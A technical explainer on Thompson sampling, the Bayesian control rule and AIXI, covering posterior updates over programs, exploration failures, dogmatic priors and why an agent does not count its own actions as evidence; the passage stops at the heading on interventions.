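# Acting by sampling from a posterior over programs: the Bayesian control rule, AIXI and the limits of both

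## What does it mean to act on a mixture of programs?

Posterior sampling is a rule for choosing actions when an agent does not know how its environment works. The agent considers a set of computer programs, each a hypothesis about the environment, and weights each program by how well it has predicted events so far. To act, the agent draws one program at random, with probability equal to its weight, and takes the action that would be best if that program were correct. Statisticians usually call this Thompson sampling, after William R. Thompson, who proposed it in 1933 for assigning patients to treatments. The version that makes a fresh draw at every step is also called the Bayesian control rule.

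The Bayesian control rule is part of the theory of universal agents, which studies how a learner should act when it can assume only that its world is computable. The best-known agent in that theory is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined in 2000. AIXI uses the same weighted set of programs, but instead of sampling one, it takes the action with the highest expected reward across the whole set.

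### The loop, and what counts as doing well

At each time step the agent takes an action and the environment returns an observation that includes a number, the reward. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) gives the example of a robot. The robot acts by moving the motors in its limbs and wheels and by sending data over a network. Its observations are the readings of cameras and other sensors. The reward comes from a human supervisor or from a module that checks whether the robot has reached a goal. The *history* is the sequence of all actions and observations so far.

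A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action after any history. An *environment* gives the probability of each possible observation after any history and action. A *program* here is a hypothesis about the environment that a computer could evaluate. Together, a policy and a program determine the probability of every history, which is the product of the policy's probability for each action and the program's probability for each observation.

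Much of reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from reward by trial and error, assumes a simpler environment. In a *Markov decision process*, the probabilities of the next observation depend only on the latest observation (the "state") and the current action. In a *bandit*, the agent observes only rewards, and each reward depends only on the action just taken. The general setting makes neither assumption. Pulling a lever at step 3 may open a door at step 3,000, and the agent may be unable to return to an earlier situation.

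The agent's aim is reward over the long run, but an infinite sum of rewards may have no finite total, so the theory discounts later rewards. The most common scheme is geometric. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and with r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on for the rewards now, one step from now and two steps from now, the *value* of a policy in an environment after a given history is the expectation of

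(1 − γ) · (r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …).

If every reward lies between 0 and 1, the factor in front keeps the value between 0 and 1 too. A policy is optimal for an environment if it reaches the highest possible value there. Leike notes that an optimal policy always exists when there are finitely many actions and observations, the rewards are bounded and the discount weights have a finite sum. Posterior sampling needs such a policy to exist whenever "what the program recommends" means "what would be optimal if the program were true". *Regret* is measured on a different scale, as the total expected reward that an agent loses by not following the best policy for the true environment.

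Discounting also determines how far ahead the agent has reason to look. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) defines the *effective horizon* as the smallest number of steps after which at most a small fraction η of the discount weight remains. For geometric discounting, this is the smallest H for which γ^H ≤ η. With γ = 0.9, the first 44 steps carry 99 per cent of the weight; with γ = 0.99, the first 459 do. Geometric discounting is unusual in that these figures don't depend on the agent's age. If step t instead has weight 1/t², the 99 per cent horizon is roughly 99t, so an agent at step 1,000 has to consider about the next 99,000 steps.

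### The mixture and its update

The agent does not know which environment it is in. It starts with a countable class of programs and a prior weight for each, all positive and summing to at most 1. The *mixture* is the weighted average of their predictions. Write h for the history, a for the action just taken, o for the observation and w(p | h) for the weight of program p after h. The mixture's probability for o is then

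ξ(o | h, a) = Σₚ w(p | h) · p(o | h, a).

When o arrives, Bayes' rule multiplies each program's weight by the probability that the program gave to o, and divides by the probability that the mixture gave to it:

w(p | h, a, o) = w(p | h) · p(o | h, a) / ξ(o | h, a).

The resulting weights are the *posterior*. A program gains weight exactly when it gave the observation a higher probability than the weighted average did. A program that makes definite predictions permanently drops to zero weight at its first mistake, while one that assigns probabilities loses only some of its weight after an unlikely observation and can regain it.

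All this assumes that the class contains the true environment. Leike calls this assumption weak when the class is large enough, such as the class of all computable environments, which universal agents use. That class needs a prior. The usual one goes back to Ray Solomonoff's work on prediction in the 1960s and gives a program of length l bits the weight 2⁻ˡ, which is the chance that l tosses of a fair coin spell out that program. Each extra bit therefore halves the starting weight. If no program in the language is the beginning of another, the weights add up to at most 1. Program lengths depend on the programming language, so the prior does too.

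This prior is *universal* because of a simple inequality. The mixture is a sum of non-negative terms, one of which belongs to the true program, so it gives any sequence of observations at least 2⁻ˡ times the probability that the true program gives it, where l is the true program's length in bits. Taking logarithms shows that if the true program is 100 bits long, the mixture's total surprise exceeds the true program's by at most 100 bits over a history of any length. The mixture therefore cannot keep predicting badly forever. But this guarantee covers only the observations that the agent's own actions bring about, not those that other actions would have produced.

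To illustrate the update, suppose there are only two programs, one 3 bits long and the other 5. Their universal weights are 1/8 and 1/32, which rescale to 0.8 and 0.2. The agent then receives an observation to which the 3-bit program assigned probability 0.25 and the 5-bit program 0.75.

| | 3-bit program | 5-bit program | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight before | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Probability of the observation | 0.25 | 0.75 | |
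| Product | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Weight after | 0.571 | 0.429 | 1 |

The mixture had given the observation probability 0.35, and dividing by that number makes the weights sum to 1 again. The shorter program still has the larger weight. Its two-bit advantage in length gave it initial odds of 4 : 1, and each observation of this kind divides those odds by three. The odds are now 4 : 3, and a second such observation would make them 4 : 9, leaving the shorter program with a weight of 0.308.

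### AIXI: one policy for the whole mixture

AIXI is the policy that maximises value when the universal mixture ξ stands in for the unknown environment. Kim and Lee write it as the choice, after each history, of the action with the greatest optimal value under ξ. To find that value, the agent works through a tree of possible futures. For each candidate action, it uses the mixture to calculate the probability of each possible observation, updates the weights for that observation, and works out its best next action under the new weights, continuing in this way through the whole discounted future. The plan therefore takes into account that the agent will learn along the way. AIXI can still stop exploring too early, which is the reason to consider alternatives.

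Researchers use AIXI as a model of a powerful goal-driven agent and as a reference point for definitions of intelligence. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) places "Universal AI" at the far end of the continuum of machine intelligence. AIXI is uncomputable, so nobody can run it.

For any fixed policy, the value under the mixture equals the weighted average of the policy's values under each program. So AIXI looks for a single policy that does well on average across the programs, and it may choose an action other than the one most likely to be best. Suppose the weights are 0.571 and 0.429, as above, and the agent cares only about the next reward. Under the 3-bit program, going left gives a reward of 0.6 and going right gives 0.5. Under the 5-bit program, left gives 0 and right gives 0.9. The expected reward is 0.343 for left and 0.671 for right, so a maximiser goes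 right every time, even though the more probable program favours left.

### The sampling rule

Posterior sampling ignores such stakes. It uses only the weights and what each program recommends. Let p(a | h) be the *action tendency* of program p: the probability it attaches to the agent's next action being a. The tendency may be part of the program itself, or it may come from the policy that is optimal if the program is true. The rule is then

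P(a | h) = Σₚ w(p | h) · p(a | h).

The probability of an action is the sum over all programs of the program's posterior weight times the probability it assigns to that action. Ortega (2026), in *Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation*, states the rule in this form for a universal prior over programs that generate whole histories. The weights change only when observations arrive, because the agent treats its own actions as interventions, which carry no evidence about the programs.

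In the example, the 3-bit program recommends left and the 5-bit program right, each with certainty. The agent therefore goes left with probability 0.571 and right with 0.429. More generally, when each program recommends its one optimal action, the agent takes an action with the same probability that it assigns to that action being the best.

Thompson proposed this in 1933 for two medical treatments with unknown success rates. *Some Bayesian Perspectives on Clinical Trials* (2026) describes it as the earliest rule for changing the allocation of patients in response to results. *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (2019) credits Thompson with first stating the two-armed bandit problem, though he never used the word "bandit".

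Thompson's reasoning was about symmetry of risk, and *On the Theory of Apportionment* (Thompson, 1935) restates it. Let P be the probability, given the results so far, that the first treatment is better, let Q = 1 − P, and let f(P) be the share of patients who get the first treatment. The risk of giving the first treatment when it is worse is Q · f(P). The corresponding risk for the second is P · f(Q), since f(Q) is the remaining share. The two risks are equal if and only if f(P) = P, and the total risk is then 2PQ.

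That argument is weaker than it looks, because equalising the risks does not minimise them. With P = 0.571, Thompson's rule picks the worse treatment with probability 0.490, whereas giving everyone the current favourite would do so with probability 0.429. Whenever one treatment is ahead, sampling is the worse choice for the current patient, so any case for it has to rest on the information it provides for treating later patients.

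Thompson also built a device that carried out the rule. He started with one white ball and one dull ball in a cardboard box, and added a white ball after each trial of the first treatment and a dull one after each trial of the second. To choose the next treatment, he shuffled the balls into a line and read the order of the colours, using a threshold for each colour that depended on that treatment's failures to date. In four simulated runs of 40 trials each, one treatment always failed and the other failed half the time. The useless treatment received 5, 9, 7 and 5 trials.

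Thompson may not have thought of the rule as random from the beginning. The statistician Don Berry points out in the interview *Celebrating 70* (2012) that in 1933 Thompson wrote about fixing the "fraction" of individuals for each treatment, not a probability. By 1935 Thompson allowed both readings.

### One draw per step, or one draw for many

Thompson's box spared him what he called "an enormous amount of calculation", because drawing gives each action the same probability as averaging. The agent draws program p with probability w(p | h), then takes action a with probability p(a | h). Summing the product w(p | h) p(a | h) over all programs gives the formula for P(a | h) again. If the agent makes a new, independent draw from the current posterior at every step, every complete history also has the same probability under either method, so an observer who saw only the history could not tell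 which one the agent had used.

In practice, sampling usually takes less computation than averaging, because the agent only has to work out what to do under one hypothesis instead of all of them. Ortega notes on his explanatory page *Thompson Sampling & Bayesian Control Rule* that the average is intractable in general.

The equivalence fails once the agent keeps a draw for more than one step. Suppose the weights are again 0.571 and 0.429, and the next observation is uninformative, so they do not change. Over two steps, the agents behave as follows.

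| | Left twice | Right twice | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh draw at each step | 0.327 | 0.184 | 0.490 |
| One draw for both steps | 0.571 | 0.429 | 0 |

The overall probability of going left at the second step is still 0.571 in both rows, but the rows differ in how that action depends on the first. If the observation is informative, the single-step probabilities differ too. Suppose the observation from the first example appears again, whichever way the agent went. An agent that redraws will then go left with probability 0.308, because the weights have changed, while an agent that keeps its original draw will still go left with probability 0.571.

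Whether it is better to hold one draw or redraw at each step depends on whether the environment rewards persistence. Suppose an agent can find out whether the 5-bit program is right only by going right ten times in a row, and learns nothing on the way. An agent that holds its draw does this with probability 0.429, while one that redraws at each step needs ten favourable draws in a row, which has a probability of about 1 in 4,800.

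Strens (2000), in *A Bayesian Framework for Reinforcement Learning*, extended posterior sampling from single choices to sequential decisions. His agent faced a Markov decision process with unknown probabilities and rewards. It drew one complete process from the posterior, computed the optimal policy for it, and followed that policy for a whole trial or for about as many steps as it was likely to need to plan ahead. Strens argued that keeping the same hypothesis makes exploration consistent over a period of time.

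He tested the method on small problems. In one, a chain of five states, going forward to the end earns 10 and turning back earns 2, but one action in five has the opposite of its intended effect. Over 256 runs, the sampling agent averaged 3,158 in its first 1,000 steps and 3,611 in the next 1,000, where an optimal policy would average 3,677. A standard learner that mixed in random actions stayed near 1,600. In a larger maze, the sampling agent at first scored 750, against 1,508 for a rival with a hand-made exploration rule, but it caught up by the eighth phase of learning. He did not compare the agent with a version that made a fresh draw at every step, so the support for holding a draw comes from the argument, not from these results.

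Ortega and Braun (2010) extended the approach to arbitrary histories in *A Minimum Relative Entropy Principle for Learning and Acting* and named it the Bayesian control rule. They dropped the assumption that the latest observation sums up the past. Each of their hypotheses pairs a set of predictions with a policy designed for the case in which those predictions are right, and the policy need not maximise reward. Their agent draws a new hypothesis at every step, which is the case in which sampling and averaging coincide. They did not call it Thompson sampling, a name that by Ortega's account became current only in 2011.

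*Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) keeps the general histories but returns to Strens's timing for resampling. The agent draws a program, follows the policy that is optimal for it through one effective horizon, and then draws again. The horizon covers all but a small fraction of the remaining discount weight. That fraction shrinks towards zero over time, so under geometric discounting the agent follows later draws for longer. With γ = 0.99, it follows one program for 459 steps when the fraction is 1/100 and for 688 steps when it is 1/1000.

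## Why sample a program instead of maximising expected reward?

Scott Garrabrant's *Geometric Exploration, Arithmetic Exploitation* (2022), which he describes as mostly propaganda for Thompson sampling, compares posterior sampling with two other rules that use the same posterior. For simplicity, the essay assumes that agents know what they want to maximise and care only about the next reward.

### Three rules for one posterior

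The *maximiser* takes the action with the highest expected reward, averaged over all programs. The *plurality rule* adds up the weights of the programs that recommend each action and takes the action with the largest total, which is the one most likely to be best. The *sampler* chooses each action with probability equal to its total.

Suppose three programs have weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the agent can choose between three actions with the following rewards.

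| Action | Program 1 (0.5) | Program 2 (0.3) | Program 3 (0.2) | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| b | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.3 |
| c | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The maximiser takes c, which has an expected reward of 0.9. The plurality rule takes a, the best action under the most probable program, and its expected reward is 0.5. The sampler takes a, b and c with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so its expected reward is 0.5 · 0.5 + 0.3 · 0.3 + 0.2 · 0.9 = 0.52. It finds the best action with probability 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38, compared with 0.5 for the plurality rule.

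Garrabrant says the plurality rule has some resistance to "Pascal's mugging", a puzzle in which a very improbable promise controls a decision because the promised reward is enormous. The sampler has the same resistance, because a program with a weight of one in a million determines only one in a million of its actions, however large a reward the program predicts. This matters little where rewards lie between 0 and 1, as they do in most of the theory of universal agents, because no reward can then be enormous. The sampler is also insensitive to the size of predicted harms. If a program of weight 0.1 predicts disaster from an action that all the others select, the sampler still takes that action nine times in ten.

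The better argument for sampling is that it leads the agent to test false beliefs that a maximiser might never test. Garrabrant imagines a program that is almost true, except that it predicts that wolves will eat the agent if it takes a certain action. Suppose this program and the true one each have a weight of 0.5. The action actually gives a reward of 1 every time, but the wolf program predicts zero reward forever after it. The only alternative gives 0.6 under both programs. The action's expected reward is at most 0.5 per step, so the maximiser chooses the alternative. Since the programs agree about everything else, their weights never change, and the maximiser never tries the action. The plurality rule also gets stuck if the wolf program has the larger weight. The sampler draws the true program half the time, so it will probably try the action within a few steps, and when no wolves appear,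 the wolf program loses all its weight.

A common fix for the maximiser is to make it act at random in a small share ε of its steps. With a fixed ε it learns that there are no wolves, but it goes on acting at random forever. If ε shrinks, say to 1/t at step t, the random steps can miss the days that matter. Suppose the program predicts wolves only on days 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. The chance that the agent never acts at random on any of those days is (1 − 1/2)(1 − 1/4)(1 − 1/8)…, or about 0.29, and in that case it never tests the prediction. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) point out in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that a slower schedule doesn't solve the problem, because some environments have features that appear even more rarely. The sampler needs no schedule, because it explores when the programs disagree about what to do, including on day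 1,024, and stops when they agree.

### Why planning ahead does not save the maximiser

Garrabrant uses the name AIXI for the one-step maximiser, but AIXI proper plans ahead and can account for the value of information. This matters when the danger is temporary. If the agent would lose only one step's reward to the wolves, and the discount factor is 0.9, trying the action once is worth 0.5 · 1 + 0.5 · (0.9 · 0.6) = 0.77. That is more than 0.6, so a planner tries it. If the predicted wolves are fatal, trying the action is worth only 0.5, so neither the planner nor the one-step maximiser tries it.

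A planner can explore too little even when nothing makes exploring look dangerous. In 2010 Laurent Orseau proved that neither AIXI nor any other Bayesian agent with a fixed prior is *weakly asymptotically optimal*. An agent has this property if the gap between its value and the best possible value, averaged over all steps so far, tends to zero in every computable environment. Hutter had conjectured in 2004 that AIXI has it, as *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) recounts.

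In Leike's short version of the proof, the agent has two actions. *Stay* gives a reward of 1/2 each time. *Explore* starts a detour on which every reward is 0, and later detours last longer. When a detour that started at step t ends, the agent is back where it began and at most a share 1/t of the discount weight remains.

Suppose a Bayesian agent in this environment explored infinitely often. Whenever it set out to explore at step t, the true value of its policy would be at most 1/t. A Bayesian agent's estimate of its own policy's value converges to the true value, because it keeps seeing the policy's results, so its estimates at those steps would tend to 0. But the environment is deterministic and always matches the program that describes it, so that program's weight never drops below its starting weight w. Staying forever is worth 1/2 under this program, and therefore at least w/2 under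 the mixture. The agent follows the best policy under the mixture, so its estimate can't fall below w/2 either. This contradiction shows that after some step t₀ the agent never explores again.

A second environment is identical until t₀, but from then on exploring gives a reward of 1. A computer can simulate it, so the agent's class contains it. The agent sees the same history as before, makes the same choices and stays forever, receiving 1/2 per step when it could have received 1. It always gave this environment some weight, but too little to make another detour worthwhile. Orseau calls this the "good enough effect".

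Lattimore and Hutter found the result somewhat surprising, because people normally assume that Bayesian agents balance exploration and exploitation in a principled way. The proof works for any prior that gives every computable environment some weight. *Stay* and *explore* are both harmless actions, and the example doesn't depend on an exaggerated fear. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains AIXI's failure to converge by the possibility of choosing a bad prior. This understates the problem, because a better prior can change which environments defeat the agent, but some computable environment always will.

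The sampling agent keeps exploring because it doesn't weigh the expected gain from a detour against the reward it would give up. At any time, the history is still consistent with some programs in which exploring has just become worthwhile. These programs keep some weight, so the agent eventually draws one and takes the detour. Leike and colleagues proved that the expected gap between the sampling agent's value and the best possible value tends to zero.

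### The dogmatic prior

Orseau's theorem leaves open how bad a maximiser's final policy can be. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) showed that it can be almost as bad as possible. They built a *dogmatic prior*, which gives positive weight to every program and still makes AIXI follow an arbitrary policy. The construction has five steps.

1. Choose any computable policy π, such as "do nothing", and a small number ε.
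2. Define a "hell" program. As long as the agent follows π, this program makes the same predictions as an ordinary universal mixture ξ. From the agent's first departure onwards it predicts a reward of 0 forever.
3. Form a new mixture, ξ′ = ½ · hell + (ε/2) · ξ. Every program in ξ keeps some weight, so the new prior is still universal.
4. Let the agent follow π. Hell and ξ give the same probability to everything that happens, so no observation changes the odds between them. Rescaled to sum to 1, their weights stay at 1/(1 + ε) and ε/(1 + ε).
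5. Compare the agent's options. Under both components, following π has the value that ξ assigns to it. A departure is worth 0 under hell and at most 1 under ξ, so at most ε/(1 + ε) overall. As long as the value of π exceeds ε, the agent has no reason to depart.

With ε = 0.01, the hell program has a weight of 0.990 and everything else has a combined weight of 0.0099. The agent then prefers a policy worth 0.02 to a departure that the ordinary mixture would value at 1. It departs from π only when it expects almost no reward from following π.

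Leike later built a version that doesn't require the mixture to be in the agent's class. It gives each program a twin that behaves identically while the agent follows π and punishes any departure from π. The new prior moves a share 1 − ε of each program's weight to its twin. The reasoning in steps 4 and 5 then applies as before.

Leike and Hutter work out the effect of a dogmatic prior in simple tasks. Suppose the agent receives a reward of 1 for each bit of a sequence that it predicts correctly, and the policy π gets every third bit right. With a prior dogmatic about π, AIXI also gets a third of the bits right, while tossing a coin would get half. A dogmatic prior can also keep AIXI on any arm of a bandit problem, or in any loop of a Markov decision process, whose average reward is above zero.

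A very small bias in the prior is enough to cause this. A universal prior is defined by a programming language, and Leike and Hutter calculate that a program for the ordinary language needs only about log₂(1/ε) extra bits in the dogmatic one, or about 7 bits for ε = 0.01. For a passive predictor, 7 extra bits of total surprise matter little, so theorists of universal prediction can mostly ignore the choice of language. The choice matters for AIXI because the bias stops it from collecting the data that would correct the bias.

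The sampler behaves differently under the same prior. About one draw in 101 selects an ordinary program. If that program prescribes a departure and the reward that follows is not 0, the hell program's prediction is false and it loses all its weight. But if hell is real, the same draw sends the agent there permanently.

### What is left of AIXI's optimality

In 2005 Hutter wrote, "We expect AIXI to be universally optimal", and several theorems seemed to support this. A paper he co-authored ten years later removed most of that support.

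| Property claimed for AIXI | What became of the claim |
|---|---|
| Pareto optimality: no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in one | True, but every policy has this property |
| The highest value averaged over all environments | True if AIXI's own prior supplies the weights, and possibly far from true otherwise |
| Self-optimisation: AIXI comes to act optimally in any class where some policy can do so from every history | True, but the class of all computable environments isn't such a class |
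| Weak asymptotic optimality | False for every prior |
| Correct prediction, in the long run, of the value of its own policy | Still stands |

Leike and Hutter show that every policy is Pareto optimal across computable environments, meaning that any rival that does better in one environment does worse in another. If a rival beats a policy somewhere, the two must choose different actions after some history. Some computable environment reproduces exactly that history, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent takes the policy's action and 0 forever if it takes any other. The rival does worse in that environment. Pareto optimality therefore doesn't distinguish AIXI from a policy that always does nothing.

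The average in the second row is also a proposed measure of intelligence, which Shane Legg and Hutter published in 2007. AIXI gets the top score by definition if it uses the same prior as the measure. If AIXI has a dogmatic prior and the measure has an ordinary one, AIXI's score can come arbitrarily close to the minimum. Conversely, any computable policy, including "do nothing", gets a nearly perfect score under some universal prior. If an agent cares only about its first m steps, there is even a prior under which all policies tie. The language that defines this prior makes every program begin with m bits that determine which of the agent's first m actions to flip. All patterns of flips have equal weight, so the agent's expectations for those steps are the same whatever it chooses.

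In a smaller class of environments, a Bayes-optimal policy can be self-optimising, meaning that its value converges to the best possible. This happens if the agent considers only Markov decision processes in which it can always get back to every state, and its effective horizon keeps growing. Leike explains that exploring such a process to a given accuracy takes a fixed number of steps, which become an ever smaller part of the effective horizon. With a bounded horizon the guarantee fails, and a dogmatic prior can trap the agent even in these processes.

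Defenders of AIXI can reply that none of this contradicts its definition. Given its prior, AIXI has the highest expected value of any policy, so an agent that explores more must expect to do worse by that prior. An agent that seriously believes that deviating from its policy leads to hell is right to follow it. Orseau's *Asymptotic non-learnability of universal agents with computable horizon functions* (2013) takes this view of its own negative result and calls AIXI's behaviour "still the most rational one". Asymptotic optimality, the rival standard, also has a weakness, because it ignores any finite number of steps, while an agent that discounts cares mostly about the near future.

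The reply seems sound if the prior expresses beliefs that somebody has reason to hold. But a universal prior is meant for an agent that starts without such beliefs, and then "optimal given the prior" rules out very little. In the forum discussion *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, a reader asks why one shouldn't simply aim for Bayes-optimality, and is told that almost every policy is Bayes-optimal for some universal prior. How much such an agent explores and what it learns depend entirely on which universal prior it has.

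Nobody has found a principled way to exclude the bad languages. Leike and Hutter call the languages behind their examples unnatural, but don't define a natural one. One could require that the agent's language and some reference language can each simulate the other with a short program. But someone would still have to choose the reference language, and the requirement would hardly exclude dogmatism about "do nothing", because that policy is very short. Participants in the forum thread *versions of aixi can be arbitrarily stupid* considered a training phase, but doubted that it would free the agent from such a prior. Forcing the agent to depart from the policy during training would immediately refute a program in which any departure leads to hell, but not one in which hell opens only after training ends.

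### Sampling as a geometric average

If the sampler doesn't maximise expected reward, it is natural to ask whether it maximises anything. Garrabrant gives an answer that starts from the plurality rule. Let q(a) be the probability with which the agent takes action a, and let W(a) be the total weight of the programs that recommend a. If one of those programs is true, the agent takes the best action with probability q(a). The ordinary weighted average of these probabilities is

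Σₐ W(a) · q(a),

and it is largest when the agent always takes the action with the greatest W. That is the plurality rule. Garrabrant replaces the ordinary average with a geometric one, which raises each probability to the power of its weight and multiplies the results:

∏ₐ q(a)^W(a).

The logarithm of this product is Σₐ W(a) · log q(a). Moving a little probability from action b to action a raises the sum at the rate W(a)/q(a) and lowers it at the rate W(b)/q(b). At the maximum, no such move can increase the sum, so W(a)/q(a) must be the same for all actions. Since W and q both sum to 1, q(a) = W(a), which is the sampling rule. In the example with weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the two averages compare as follows.

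| Policy | Ordinary average | Geometric average |
|---|---|---|
| Always a | 0.5 | 0 |
| Always c | 0.2 | 0 |
| One third each | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| a, b, c with 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.357 |

The sampler keeps exploring because the product has a factor of 0, and is therefore 0, if the agent never takes the action recommended by a program with any weight. Garrabrant compares this to proportional representation and to Nash bargaining, a theory in which parties agree on the outcome that maximises the product of their gains. The restatement of sampling as maximising a geometric average is exact except when actions tie. It doesn't show that a geometric average is the right thing to maximise, so the case for sampling still depends on what the agent learns.

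One could also apply the geometric average to the expected rewards, without first finding each program's best action. In the example, this would select c. A reply under the essay notes that this rule depends on where the zero of the reward scale lies. Adding the same constant to every reward can change its choice, but doesn't affect the maximiser, the plurality rule or the sampler. Replacing rewards with each action's probability of being best avoids this problem, but loses the information that c is nearly as good as the best action under every program.

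### What counts as one program?

Two posteriors that give the same mixture lead the maximiser to act in the same way, but the sampler can act differently under each. Take the three programs and merge the first two into one program of weight 0.8, whose predictions are their weighted average. Under the merged program, a gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, b gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.375, and c gives 0.9 for certain. Since c is now the best action under both remaining programs, the sampler always takes it. Its expected reward rises from 0.52 to 0.9, although the mixture's predictions are unchanged.

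A reader commenting under Garrabrant's essay turns this into an objection. A suitcase has a six-digit combination lock, and the reward is 10 for a correct guess, 1 for a wrong guess and 9 for passing. With a million equally likely combinations, a guess is worth 1.000009 on average, so the maximiser passes. If each combination is a separate program, however, the best action under each program is to guess its combination, so the sampler never passes and almost always gets 1 instead of 9. The plurality rule fails in the same way. The guess cannot be defended as exploration, because the sampler still guesses in another version the commenter describes, where an agent that passes also gets to test a combination. The problem disappears if a single program describes the combination as random, because passing is the best action under that program.

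Leike and colleagues give a similar example in which future rewards count. A bandit has n + 1 arms. The first arm always gives a reward slightly below 1, one of the others gives 1, and the rest give 0. Each program has a different arm giving 1. Suppose n is 1,000, the first arm gives 0.95 and the discount factor is 0.9. The maximiser always takes the first arm, so over 1,000 steps it collects 50 less reward than the best arm would give. A sampler that redraws at every step tries about half of the other arms before finding the best one, so it collects about 500 less.

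The reply to the lock objection in the comments is that the averaging could indeed be set up differently, but that the sampler behaves well in the long run. Garrabrant thinks that uncertainty falls into clusters, with ordinary averages inside each cluster and a geometric average across them, and that the right boundary depends on context. A single cluster that contains everything gives the maximiser, which fails to explore. Clusters can also be too small. Suppose an agent earns 1 for each correct guess about a coin that lands heads with probability 0.7. If one program describes the coin, the agent always guesses heads and is right 70 per cent of the time. But we could instead describe 1,000 tosses with deterministic programs, one for each possible sequence, weighted to give the same mixture. The sampler would then guess heads only 70 per cent of the time and be right with probability 0.49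 + 0.09 = 0.58, and more tosses would not improve that.

The universal class contains both coarse and fine programs, so it doesn't settle where the boundary should fall. For the lock, it includes a program that treats the combination as random and a million programs that each specify one. Specifying a combination takes about 20 bits, so each of the million has roughly a millionth of the coarse program's weight, and together they weigh about as much as it does. As a rough estimate, a sampler with a universal prior would pass half the time. A different programming language could change that share a lot in either direction.

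The universal mixture is the coarsest program of all. AIXI's class includes programs that compute ever closer lower bounds on their probabilities, with no way to tell how close the bounds are. The mixture is such a program, so it belongs to its own class and can have its own prior weight. Leike and colleagues observe that this weight can be arbitrarily close to 1. If it is 0.99, it stays at 0.99 forever, because the mixture never predicts better or worse than the average. The sampler then follows AIXI's policy in 99 draws out of 100, and its expected value under the prior is almost as high as AIXI's.

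The convergence theorem for sampling holds for any prior that gives the true program some weight, even though AIXI can stay stuck forever. The two results are compatible because all draws share one history. In Orseau's second environment, one of the rare other draws eventually takes the detour and finds that exploring now gives a reward of 1. From then on, the draws that follow AIXI's policy can use this observation, and they explore too. Leike makes the general point that a Bayes-optimal policy learns to act well on a history that contains enough exploration, even if another policy did the exploring. The designer can make the expected loss of reward from the extra draws as small as desired, but the rarer they are, the longer the agent may have to wait for the one that makes the discovery.

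## Why must the agent not treat its own actions as evidence?

The agents in the previous section learn only from observations. AIXI has to, because the programs in its class assign no probabilities to the agent's actions. The Bayesian control rule uses programs with action tendencies, so each action also has a probability under every program. Using that probability in Bayes' rule would be a mistake, and Ortega and Braun derived their rule by working out why.

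### One agent in place of many specialists

Ortega and Braun start from a design problem. A designer has a specialist agent for each of countably many possible environments. Before the interaction starts, environment m is drawn at random with probability P(m). The designer doesn't learn which environment was drawn, and wants a single agent whose behavior is, on average, as close as possible to that of the specialist for that environment.

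The measure of closeness is *relative entropy*. If the specialist gives outcome x the probability p(x) and the agent gives it q(x), the relative entropy is

Σₓ p(x) · log₂ (p(x) / q(x)).

This is the average number of extra bits needed to record the specialist's outcomes with a code designed for the agent's probabilities. It is zero if the two sets of probabilities agree and positive otherwise. Suppose a specialist pulls lever 1 with probability 0.9 and lever 2 with probability 0.1. An agent that chooses by tossing a fair coin is 0.531 bits away from the specialist at each step, and an agent that never pulls lever 2 is infinitely far away.

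Ortega and Braun first try the obvious criterion. For each specialist, they take the histories that it would produce in its own environment, and average over them how far the agent's action probabilities and predictions are from the specialist's. They add up all the steps and weight the totals by P(m). The agent that minimises the result is an ordinary Bayesian mixture, which takes action a with probability

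Σₘ w(m | h) · P(a | m, h),

where the weights, before rescaling to sum to 1, are

w(m | h) = P(m) · ∏ₖ P(aₖ | m, past) · ∏ₖ P(oₖ | m, past, aₖ).

The first product runs over the past actions and the second over the past observations. These weights are correct for someone who watches a specialist at work. A spectator who sees lever 1 pulled repeatedly has good reason to think that the specialist who prefers lever 1 is choosing the actions. But the designer's agent produced those actions itself, by drawing from its own weights, so they give it no such reason.

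### How the mixture goes wrong

Suppose there are two specialists, each with a weight of 0.5. Specialist 1 pulls lever 1 with probability 0.9 and specialist 2 does so with probability 0.1. The agent draws a specialist, follows it, and happens to pull lever 1. If it counts this as evidence, specialist 1's weight becomes

0.5 · 0.9 / (0.5 · 0.9 + 0.5 · 0.1) = 0.9.

The agent now pulls lever 1 again with probability 0.82. If it does, the weight becomes 0.81 / (0.81 + 0.01) = 0.988, so the agent is almost certain which environment it is in even though it has observed nothing.

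The error is easy to miss because it cancels out over many runs. Half the time the agent pulls lever 2 first, which moves the weight to 0.1 instead of 0.9, so the average weight stays at 0.5. But the agent still ends each run nearly certain of one specialist, and in half of the runs it is the wrong one. As long as the observations are uninformative, the agent's actions have the same distribution as if it had drawn one specialist at the start and kept it.

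Informative observations may not correct this. Suppose the right lever pays out with probability 0.75 and the wrong one with probability 0.25, and the agent pulls lever 1 twice without a payout. The table gives the weight of specialist 1 for an agent that counts its own actions as evidence and for one that does not.

| Event | Counts its actions | Ignores its actions |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5 | 0.5 |
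| Pulls lever 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| No payout | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Pulls lever 1 again | 0.964 | 0.25 |
| No payout | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Each failure divides the odds for specialist 1 by three, as it should. But in the first column each pull also multiplies the odds by nine, so a failed pull triples them, and the agent would grow more confident in specialist 1 even if it lost on lever 1 a hundred times in a row.

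### Interventions

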